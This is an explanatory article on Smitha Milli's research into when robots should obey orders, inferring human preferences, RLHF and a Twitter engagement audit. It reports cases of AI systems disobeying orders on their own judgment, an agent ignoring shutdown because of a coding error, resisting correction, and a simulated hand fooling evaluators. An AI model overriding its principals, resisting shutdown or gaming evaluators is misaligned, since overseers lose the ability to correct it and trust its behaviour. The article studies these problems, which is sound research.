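# Smitha Milli on obedience, inferred preferences and recommender systems

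## When a robot should disobey: the 2017 result and its limits

Smitha Milli is an AI researcher who studies how a machine should work out what people want when their orders, clicks and answers are imperfect evidence of it. They took a bachelor's degree and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, with Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt as advisers. Milli was then a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell Tech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Smitha Milli*, and is now a research scientist in the AI & Society group at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Smitha Milli*. Milli has done nearly all of this research with co-authors.

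Much of it starts from the idea of a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. The machine usually does not know this rule. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring it from behaviour: an algorithm observes what someone does and searches for the scores that best explain those choices. To do that it needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) person, who picks better options more often but makes random mistakes:

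P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person picks action a, and Q(a) is the total reward they can expect from it. The number β (beta) measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. On social media, the behaviour is engagement, which means clicking on a post, liking it, replying, reposting or lingering. Revealed and stated preferences can differ. In the talk *Intentionally Curated, Collectively Constrained*, Milli (2025) pointed out that algorithms built on engagement often amplify angry or divisive posts that users say they would rather not see.

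### Obeying an order or acting on an estimate

The earliest of these problems is when a robot should follow an order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Stuart Russell set out a mathematical model of it in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, presented at the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. By "robot" they mean any autonomous system. In their opening examples, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but should keep control when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

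In the model, a person and a robot share one reward function, which only the person knows. Each round, the person orders an action, and the robot carries out that action or a different one. The reward is a weighted sum, R(a) = θ · φ(a), where φ(a) lists the features of an action (such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb) and θ holds the weights the person gives them. The robot estimates θ from the orders so far. This is inverse reinforcement learning, with orders as the observed behaviour. For most of the paper the rounds are independent, so the robot's actions don't affect the next situation.

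Two quantities describe the robot. Its obedience is the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward from its own choice over the ordered one:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

The first theorem concerns a robot with a correct model, meaning the right features, the right starting beliefs about θ and the right account of the person's mistakes. After each order, this robot updates its beliefs, averages the possible values of θ, weighted by their probability, and takes the action with the highest reward under that average. Its expected reward in every round is at least as high as a blindly obedient robot's. This is because reward is linear in θ, so the best action under the average θ also has the highest expected reward given all the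 orders so far. The ordered action is one of the candidates, so its expected reward can't be higher.

This robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational, according to a companion theorem. A perfectly rational person's order is the best action under every θ that fits their past orders, and therefore under the average too. If the person sometimes errs, the robot will eventually have evidence that another action is better than the one ordered.

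In an invented example, a robot can do A or B. One is worth +1 to the person and the other −1, and the robot starts with even odds on which is which. The person orders the better action 70% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.42. They have ordered A four times and now order B. Each order for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 7/3, and the order for B divides them by 7/3. The final odds are (7/3)^3, or about 12.7 to 1, in favour of A, which is a probability of 0.927. Refusing the order and doing A therefore has an expected reward of 0.927 − 0.073, or about +0.85, compared with about −0.85 for obeying.

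Suppose A really is the good action. Eventually the robot does A every round and earns 1, where a blindly obedient robot would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The advantage settles at 0.6 and obedience at 70%, the share of orders that were right. Milli and colleagues prove the general version: any robot whose estimate converges on the true θ ends up with the largest advantage available, and by then it follows an order only when the order is optimal. Worse judgement leaves more to gain. With a person who is right 60% of the time the ceiling in the example rises to 0.8, but each order shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so the robot needs longer to get there. The same pattern appeared in simulations with ten actions, ten features and random weights. (The paper divides by β where the formula above multiplies, so its standard setting of 2 is a β of 0.5 in that formula.)

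The model also treats θ as fixed, so the robot cannot distinguish someone who changed their mind between the fourth and fifth orders from someone who made a mistake.

### What happens when the robot's model is wrong

The results so far assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. The second half of the paper drops that assumption and studies errors in the model, known as misspecification. In one set of simulations, the person's reward depended on ten features, while the robot's model had anywhere from one to twenty. Robots with extra, irrelevant features still reached the maximum advantage, and were more obedient along the way than robots with the correct features. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and their advantage could turn negative, in which case they would have served the person better by obeying.

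The asymmetry makes sense because a robot with too many features can learn to give the useless ones no weight, while a robot with too few cannot represent the person's reason for an order and so treats the order as a mistake. In the extreme case of ten actions and a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, whatever its weight, so the robot treats an order for any of the other eight as a mistake.

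The robots in these simulations used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders received so far most probable, instead of the averaging method. This estimate uses no starting beliefs about θ. Averaging over every possible θ takes a lot of computation in complex settings, which is the usual reason for such shortcuts, but Milli and colleagues found two other reasons.

The maximum-likelihood robot obeys a first order unless the order is dominated, meaning that no possible preference would justify it. With only one order to explain, the robot looks for the weights θ that make that order most probable. If any weights make the ordered action the best one, scaling them up pushes the order's probability towards 1, so the estimate favours the order and the robot obeys. (The weights could be scaled up without limit, so the theorem caps the size of θ at some large value.) An order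 is dominated if, for example, it asks for the middle of three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weights that put the middle action ahead of one neighbour put it behind the other, so it is never the single best action. If any robot that acts on an estimate of θ follows a given first order, the maximum-likelihood robot follows it too. The averaging robot has no such guarantee, because strong starting beliefs can outweigh one order.

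The other reason is that a wrong β does not change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions. In the likelihood, β and θ appear only as a product, so a robot whose β is twice the true value infers weights half as large, and halving every weight does not change the ranking of actions. A wrong β can change the actions of the averaging robot, which is optimal in theory, because β also sets how much an order counts against its starting beliefs. In the example of A and B, if the robot starts at 10 to 1 in favour of B, the five orders at 70% accuracy favour A by 12.7 to 1, so it narrowly refuses B. If it assumes the person is only 60% accurate, the same orders favour A by only 1.5^3, about 3.4 to 1, and it obeys.

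The rule about first orders also lets the robot detect missing features. During a trial period, it obeys every order while computing what it would have done if that order had been the only one it ever received. If dominated orders are rare, it should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. (The paper prints "undominated" here, but the argument needs "dominated".) If the share of orders it would have obeyed is well below one, too many orders make no sense under its list of features, and it stays obedient permanently. Otherwise it switches to acting on its estimate. With a trial of ten orders, robots with this check earned more than robots without it when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

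Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should in the long run aim for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now it is crucial for robots to err on the side of obedience. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) express a similar reservation in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They note that researchers in the small field of disobedient machines agree such machines are necessary, but add that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not always accept a refusal.

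### The incorrigibility objection

Within months of the paper's appearance, Ryan Carey took its model and broke it on purpose. A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, which includes letting them shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and others had argued that a robot unsure of its reward function has reason to accept shutdown, because the instruction is itself evidence about the reward. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what becomes of that reason when the robot's code contains a mistake. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an older name for what researchers now mostly call assistance games: a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows.)

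In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sign error has a one-in-ten chance of making the robot compute 2 + 52θ instead. A robot with the error takes the risky path whatever the person orders, since 2 and 54 both beat 1. When θ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the game's maximum payoff of 2. Offering a shutdown option halfway along the risky path changes nothing, because the robot is uncertain only about θ, and no value of θ makes stopping look worthwhile under its formula. Hard-coding the robot to stop on command raises the expected value to 0.9, but this gain disappears if the robot has a route that avoids the point where the command works.

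Carey acknowledges that none of this contradicts the first theorem, which requires correct beliefs about θ. He argues that people want a shutdown button for cases where something else has already failed. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors.

The 2017 paper anticipates the general worry, and its trial period guards against one kind of error. Carey grants that such a trial can stop a robot with a bad model from acting on it, but describes an error that the trial misses. In Carey's example, a robot's software gives a good action and a bad one the same label, and the robot always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. During the trial the person keeps ordering the good action, so the robot's predictions look perfect. After the trial it performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good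 action was "shut down", the robot ignores shutdown orders forever. The first-order check would not catch this error either, because the method detects orders that the robot cannot explain, and the person's orders make complete sense under the faulty labels.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* has since shown that small changes to three assumptions behind the shutdown result can yield agents that resist correction. The assumptions are that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that giving feedback places no burden on the human. A commenter on that work took a milder view of Carey's case, agreeing that misspecification is a real problem but arguing that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. That is fair, but a safeguard that depends on the whole model being right still differs from one that depends on only a small part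 of it being right.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, builds on that difference. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he makes deference an objective of its own rather than deriving it from uncertainty about reward. He places it in a strict ranking with four other objectives, including separate ones for keeping the off switch accessible and doing the task. The older approach still has the limits that Carey identified. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates that this approach requires the agent's uncertainty to be well calibrated and the human's interventions to be reasonably rational, and that the case for deference weakens as either condition is less fully met.

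### Are people teaching, or just acting?

The 2017 paper varied how noisy the person was but always modeled the person as noisily rational. People who know that a robot is learning from them may instead choose informative actions over merely good ones. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what a robot should assume when it cannot tell whether a person is doing this.

In their example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and has to learn whether walking on grass is fine too. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who just wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. When a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, sees someone take the pavement, it moves from even odds to 2 to 1 that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the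 person is teaching, concludes that grass is forbidden, which may well be false if the person is literal.

Milli and Dragan proved that the pedagogic robot's mistake is the worse one in any game where person and robot share a payoff U:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person, also by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The two mismatched pairs rank second and last. The proof requires only that people's teaching not make things worse, so they need not be perfect teachers.

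They then tested the ranking on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from sixty online participants. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or carry a penalty of 2 points a tile, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their route, and they also earned the learner's points. A robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who were not teaching, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

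Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of these people. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in simulation, so real people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

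Giving the pedagogic robot a better model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan use a toy case to show that a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can be worse at inferring what they want. The case has two possible rewards and three behaviours. The first behaviour occurs only under one reward and the third only under the other, so each identifies the reward, while the second occurs under both. One model matches the overall frequencies better and makes the data four times as probable as a rival model does. The rival is wrong about how often the third behaviour occurs, which does no harm, and right about what the second implies. It assigns the true rewards a joint probability of 4/27, against 1/8 for the better predictor. (The paper prints a wrong exponent for the 4/27 figure, though its claim holds.)

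Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic reading because it gives the person more control. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes. For the first shape, the person's only good move is to place a block at the side; for the second, side and top are equally good. A side placement therefore shifts a literal robot's odds towards the first shape by a factor of two at most. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the second shape, a person who wants the first can't stop it from building the second in that step. A robot that treats the move as a signal chooses correctly from any starting belief, because someone who wanted the second shape would have placed the block on top.

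This is a good argument against the literal robot, and it uses the same notion of correction as Carey's. But the result assumes a person who does signal, in the limit of perfect rationality, and the tests involve no human participants. If a literal person in the same game wants the second shape and happens to place a block at the side, the signal-reading robot builds the first shape with full confidence, while a literal robot leaning towards the second would have finished it correctly. The 2019 ranking still holds, and which robot is safer depends on who is using it.

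### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years, experiments in this field used toy problems with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell and Dragan, moved to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, mostly because its early guesses about the plan were wrong and lost it points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the player's next moves, and a separate search procedure, like the one in the Go program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to choose an action.

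The assistant significantly reduced the number of building actions real players needed. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also handled corrections in the spirit of the 2017 paper. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes this as strong empirical performance but treats provably optimal learning for such games as still an open problem.

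Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player. The two that assumed near-optimal pursuit of reward, one of which approximated the noisily rational person, were by far the worst at predicting what people did. The models that produced the best assistants combined imitation of real players with planning. The experiment could not test the failure that turned the advantage negative in 2017, because any arrangement of blocks counts as a possible plan, so the player's true goal is always among those the assistant can represent.

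## Inferring what people want from what they do, 2017-2021

The robot in the 2017 obedience paper learned from orders. Most robots also have a reward function that an engineer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this function as evidence of what the engineer wants, whereas designers usually treat it as the definition of the task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argued that an engineer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so it shows what the engineer wants only in those situations.

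### A written reward as evidence

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes its reward function with only dirt, grass and targets in mind. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. The function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model Alice as noisily rational at writing reward functions:

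P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here w holds the weights Alice actually puts on each feature, and w̃ holds the weights she writes down. ξ is a path the robot takes in the training environment when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the features along that path, such as squares of grass. Alice is more likely to write a function if it produces behaviour she likes in training, and β measures how good she is at choosing such functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible w from w̃.

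No path in training crosses lava, so the true weight on lava multiplies a count of zero whatever Alice writes. Every value of that weight therefore explains her choice equally well, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

The exact calculation is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every function Alice could have written. One shortcut is for the robot to work out how it would behave in training under w̃, then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. The more the robot trusts the designer, the larger β is.

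A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it if it maximises expected reward. In an invented example, each step has a reward of −1 and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A four-step route over one lava square has an average reward of −4 and an eight-step detour has a reward of −8, so the robot crosses the lava. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* instead samples possible weights and picks the path with the best worst case. Here the worst cases are −14 and −8, so it takes the detour. It would also take the detour if the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold, a drawback that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

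Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If one action's features are all coded as zero, it scores 0 under every set of weights, while a second action scores below 0 in the worst case unless every set of weights favours that second action. The cautious robot then picks the first action because of an arbitrary coding choice. Of the three reference points the team tried, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar.

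The main experiments used simulated grids called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot's sensors could identify every terrain, including lava, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava and did much better than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did well when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. Alice's function could have relied on either sensor, so the robot went to a target on which both agreed.

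In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and received fifty noisy numbers for each square. The results held up when the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. Every method did much worse when the reward used a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

The experimenters chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random rather than getting them from human designers, so the model of how designers err remained untested. The method also needs a reasonable approximation of the true reward among its candidates. The same weakness made robots with missing features disobey when they should have obeyed in the obedience paper. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, kept the inference but had the robot ask the designer to choose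 between reward functions, picking the most informative questions. This did substantially better in test environments than the original method.

### Feedback as a choice among options

Writing a reward function is one of nine kinds of feedback that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, brought under a single formula. Others include demonstrations, spoken instructions and pushing a robot's arm. In each case the person chooses an option c from a set C:

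P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c′))])

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. A reward function r scores robot behaviour, so it cannot directly score a sentence or the press of a switch. The grounding function ψ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, which r can score. For Alice, the options are the reward functions she could have written, and ψ maps each one to the behaviour it produces in training.

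An invented example shows how this works. A robot does not know whether a person minds it driving over a rug, and starts with even odds. β is 1, and the rewards are as follows:

| Robot's behaviour | Person minds | Person doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Drives over the rug | −4 | −1 |
| Goes round it | −2 | −2 |
| Stops and never arrives | −3 | −3 |

In a comparison, the person sees two paths and picks one. ψ leaves the paths unchanged because they are already robot behaviour. A person who minds picks the path round the rug with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, and a person who doesn't mind picks it with probability 0.27. If the person picks that path, the robot's belief that they mind rises from 50% to 77%.

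In a demonstration, the person shows the robot one path out of all those they could have shown. Suppose five paths cross the rug and one goes round it. Someone who minds the robot crossing the rug shows the path round it with probability 0.60, while someone who doesn't mind shows it with probability 0.07, mostly because five better paths were available. Seeing the person choose the path round the rug raises the robot's belief that they mind to 90%.

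The third case is switching the robot off as it heads for the rug. The person could have done nothing, so C has two options. "Off" maps to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing" maps to the rest of its planned path. Someone who minds presses the switch with probability 0.73 and someone who doesn't with probability 0.12, so a press raises the belief that the person minds to 86%. If the robot left "do nothing" out of C, the press would have probability 1 either way and the robot would learn nothing from it.

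If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the robot can combine different types by multiplying their probabilities. It can also choose which type to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative type to request early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

Developers also use comparisons to train language models, with answers in place of the paths in the rug example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function to those choices and then train the model to score well on it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) reports that RLHF and its variants have shaped ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry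 model, in which a rater prefers answer 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers.

### Wrong options and wrong models of error

The demonstration was strong evidence only because the robot assumed that five paths over the rug were open. If a locked door had blocked all five, the person would have had only one path to take, and the robot's belief should have stayed at 50%. Jeon and colleagues recognised this danger and warned that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

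When a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from, the harm depends on the kind of error. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

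Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated each on grids with lava. They measured how much true reward the robot lost by using the wrong option set. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

The worst class had a mean loss of 2.059, compared with 0.228 for the next worst. In this class, the best option is missing from the person's set, and each set contains options that the other lacks. The person's choice can then be the worst option in the robot's set. For example, if a person takes a long path through lava because their only alternative is worse, the robot infers that they like lava and long paths. The median loss was zero in every class, so the high mean comes from a few very large losses.

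Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set, which makes the worst class less likely. This limits the damage but does not remove it, since the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming too large a set.

The model of human error can be wrong too. The standard formula for comparing two clips of robot behaviour adds up the reward in each. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier findings that people's choices better fit a rule that measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. A single β is also a crude summary of a person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, because people attend to some features more carefully than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes giving each rater their own β, but notes that this is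 still one number per rater, the same in every context.

Lang and Forré study an error that amounts to a faulty grounding function. In one early experiment, human evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, and the evaluators approved because they believed it had grasped the ball. If the designers knew what the evaluators believed, they could interpret the approval as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré prove that this can recover the evaluators' values completely if the evaluators' beliefs, across everything they are shown, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They concede that nobody can specify such beliefs exactly.

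### Can behaviour identify preferences at all?

Behaviour depends on what a person wants and on how they turn wants into actions, and an observer sees neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can assume any method of planning. The same behaviour could come from someone who rationally pursues their goals, someone who wants nothing and acts from habit, or someone who hates everything they do and always picks the worst option. Neither a better model of people nor watching them in more situations would remove this more basic ambiguity.

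A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, because the perverse explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. (This part of the argument is not fully formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.) In the noisily rational formula, for example, reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged, so the modeller has to rule out the perverse reading by assuming that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that no amount of observation can supply them.

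Even with that assumption, small errors can matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the noisily rational model is robust to several kinds of error, but not to even a slight error about how much a person discounts later rewards or how actions change the world. In the worst case, such an error can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one on their scale from 0 to 1, a distance at which the two are almost unrelated. They also found that tiny changes in observed behaviour can mislead, but this result relies on people barely caring about any outcome, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely.

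Milli and Dragan had shown that one model can predict people's behaviour better than another but infer their wishes less accurately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the methods of economists and computer scientists, makes the general point that a model can match behaviour perfectly and still yield the wrong rewards if its assumptions are wrong. Its predictions may then fail when circumstances change. Preferences are even harder to infer when people are still learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if an observer knows only that someone's choices approach the best ones over time, the observer can generally learn only the person's favourite action in each situation, not how they rank the others.

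*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pairwise ratings of language models' answers reveal only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of answers that raters compared. Ratings can also form cycles that no reward function can reproduce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers (a, b, c and d) in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these ratings gives a and b a lower average score than c and d, even though direct comparisons of a and b with c and d, averaged on a log-odds scale, favour a and b.

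One response to the ambiguity is to plan for every reward function that fits the feedback. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across that set. The Lavaland robot is cautious in a similar way, but Lazzati and Metelli also calculate the size of the loss, so a designer can tell when the feedback is too uninformative to act on. The method works only if the true reward function is in the set, so it does not protect against a wrong model of the person.

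Another response is to add a signal whose meaning is already known. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this for reward models that estimate both an answer's average quality and how much opinions of it vary. Pairwise ratings alone are not enough to determine both, but they are enough when combined with judgements of whether each answer meets two fixed standards.

### One trusted button on Twitter

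Milli had used a trusted signal of this kind five years earlier, on a platform with millions of users, in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021). The paper starts from the problem that recommender systems usually rank items by a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes, replies and so on, and someone has to choose the weights. People may click on a post to find out what it is, or reply because it made them angry. Milli did the work as an intern at Twitter, where Luca Belli was an employee and Hardt was a paid consultant.

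Their method treats whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no variable. It learns what each behaviour indicates from that behaviour's statistical relationship to one trusted signal, the anchor, rather than assuming that clicks and replies are noisily rational choices. On Twitter the anchor was the "See less often" button, and the team assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. This is an explicit normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, about a single button.

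The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, their chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value the tweet.
- Pressing the button does not influence any of the other recorded behaviours.
- Once someone has pressed the button, the behaviours that made a press more likely, such as clicking first, reveal nothing further about value.

As an invented example, suppose the anchor depends only on value, and users press the button on 1% of the tweets they don't value and 0.01% of the tweets they do value. If they press it on 0.4% of the tweets they clicked, those tweets must be a mixture of the two kinds, and the valued share is (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.01), or about 61%. If they press it on 0.05% of the tweets they retweeted, the valued share is about 96%.

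If the rate among clicked tweets were 2%, the formula would give a share of about −101%. An impossible answer means that an assumption is false, and the team's simplest model produced many such answers. It treated all behaviours as unrelated once value was known, and it gave clicked tweets a "probability" of −1.19 of being valued. A second model accounted for actions that require other actions, but it still rated clicked tweets as less likely to be valued than the average tweet. The team then noticed that users often open a tweet to see what it is before pressing "See less often", so clicks and presses go together for reasons unrelated to dislike. The final model added this link.

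They fitted it to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithms had chosen to send. These are the estimated probabilities that a user valued a tweet, given each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Probability of value |
|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.932 |
| Liked | 0.949 |
| Retweeted | 0.956 |
| Lingered over 20 seconds | 0.991 |

The order is more informative than the numbers, because the model arbitrarily assumes that users value half of all tweets. The high score for replies fits poorly with the example of the angry reply, and the 2023 audit of Twitter's feed later provided evidence on that point. The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user to the app (0.906), but not if they were already there when they clicked it (0.641).

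Milli and colleagues assessed their measure using the standards that psychologists use for tests, which list five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. They did not report whether engagement rose, since a measure meant to differ from engagement cannot be judged by it. They examined one kind of evidence, internal structure, by checking that every behaviour except opting out of notifications raised the probability of value, and that stronger signals such as likes raised it more than clicks did. This is fairly weak evidence, because they had revised the model after earlier versions failed the same check. They described the other kinds of evidence but did not collect them, such as users' explanations of why they press each button, comparisons of the scores with surveys of what people value, and whether users complain or leave once the scores determine what they see.

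The team also flagged one step as a heuristic to use with care. The model requires estimates of how often people click on tweets they value and on tweets they don't, which nobody can observe. The team made these estimates by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the first group and half of the second. Any extra clicking in the second group was then treated as a sign of value. But the team pointed out that if the algorithm had been built to attract clicks, people may have clicked more on its choices without valuing them more. The estimates would then retain some of the confusion between engagement and value that the method was meant to remove.

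## What Twitter's algorithm amplified: the 2023 audit and later tests

The 2021 study inferred what Twitter users valued from their behaviour and one trusted button. In February 2023, five months before Twitter became X, Milli asked users directly, together with Micah Carroll, Yike Wang, Sashrika Pandey, Sebastian Zhao and Anca Dragan. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for people with the tweets those people said they wanted. It appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in the journal PNAS Nexus in March 2025.

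### Separating the algorithm from the user

Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering for two minutes or more. Earlier research had found that emotional and hostile tweets attract more engagement, but that does not show that the algorithm spreads them, since people may see them because they follow angry accounts. Researchers had met the same problem on YouTube. They found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many had suspected that recommendations were responsible.

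The audit compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment. The 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least fifty accounts. Each installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while an overlay hid those tweets from view. The team also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. This reverse-chronological feed already reflects whom the person chose to follow, so that choice cannot explain a difference between the two feeds.

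One innocent explanation remains, which is that the algorithm was showing people the angry political posts they wanted. Someone might follow a friend who posts about football and politics but want only the furious political posts, and an algorithm that picks those posts would be choosing what they would have picked themselves. To test for this, the team asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown, and they could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no". If engagement were a good guide to people's deliberate wishes, the ranked tweets should have scored higher than the newest ones.

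Participants also rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions it made them feel. For political tweets they judged the leaning, said whether the author was hostile to the other side, and reported how the tweet made them feel about the left and the right. The survey mixed both feeds in random order. The team had registered its hypotheses and analysis beforehand, which limits the scope for picking out striking results afterwards. People could take part up to four times, and the final data covered 1,730 pairs of feeds. (The plan was for 2,000, but the money ran out.)

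### Angrier tweets, and political tweets that people liked less

The audit gives its effects in standard deviations (SD). For each question, the team averaged each person's answers within each feed and then compared the feeds:

effect = (mean for ranked feed − mean for chronological feed) / SD for chronological feed

The SD measures how much participants differed from one another. For example, 8.5% of tweets in the chronological feed expressed out-group animosity, compared with 11.6% in the ranked feed. The share had an SD of about 13 percentage points, so the 3.1-point rise is an effect of 0.24 SD.

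Partisanship, a tweet's distance from the political centre in either direction, rose by 0.24 SD. Expressed anger rose by 0.47 SD across all tweets and by 0.75 SD among political ones. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other political side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

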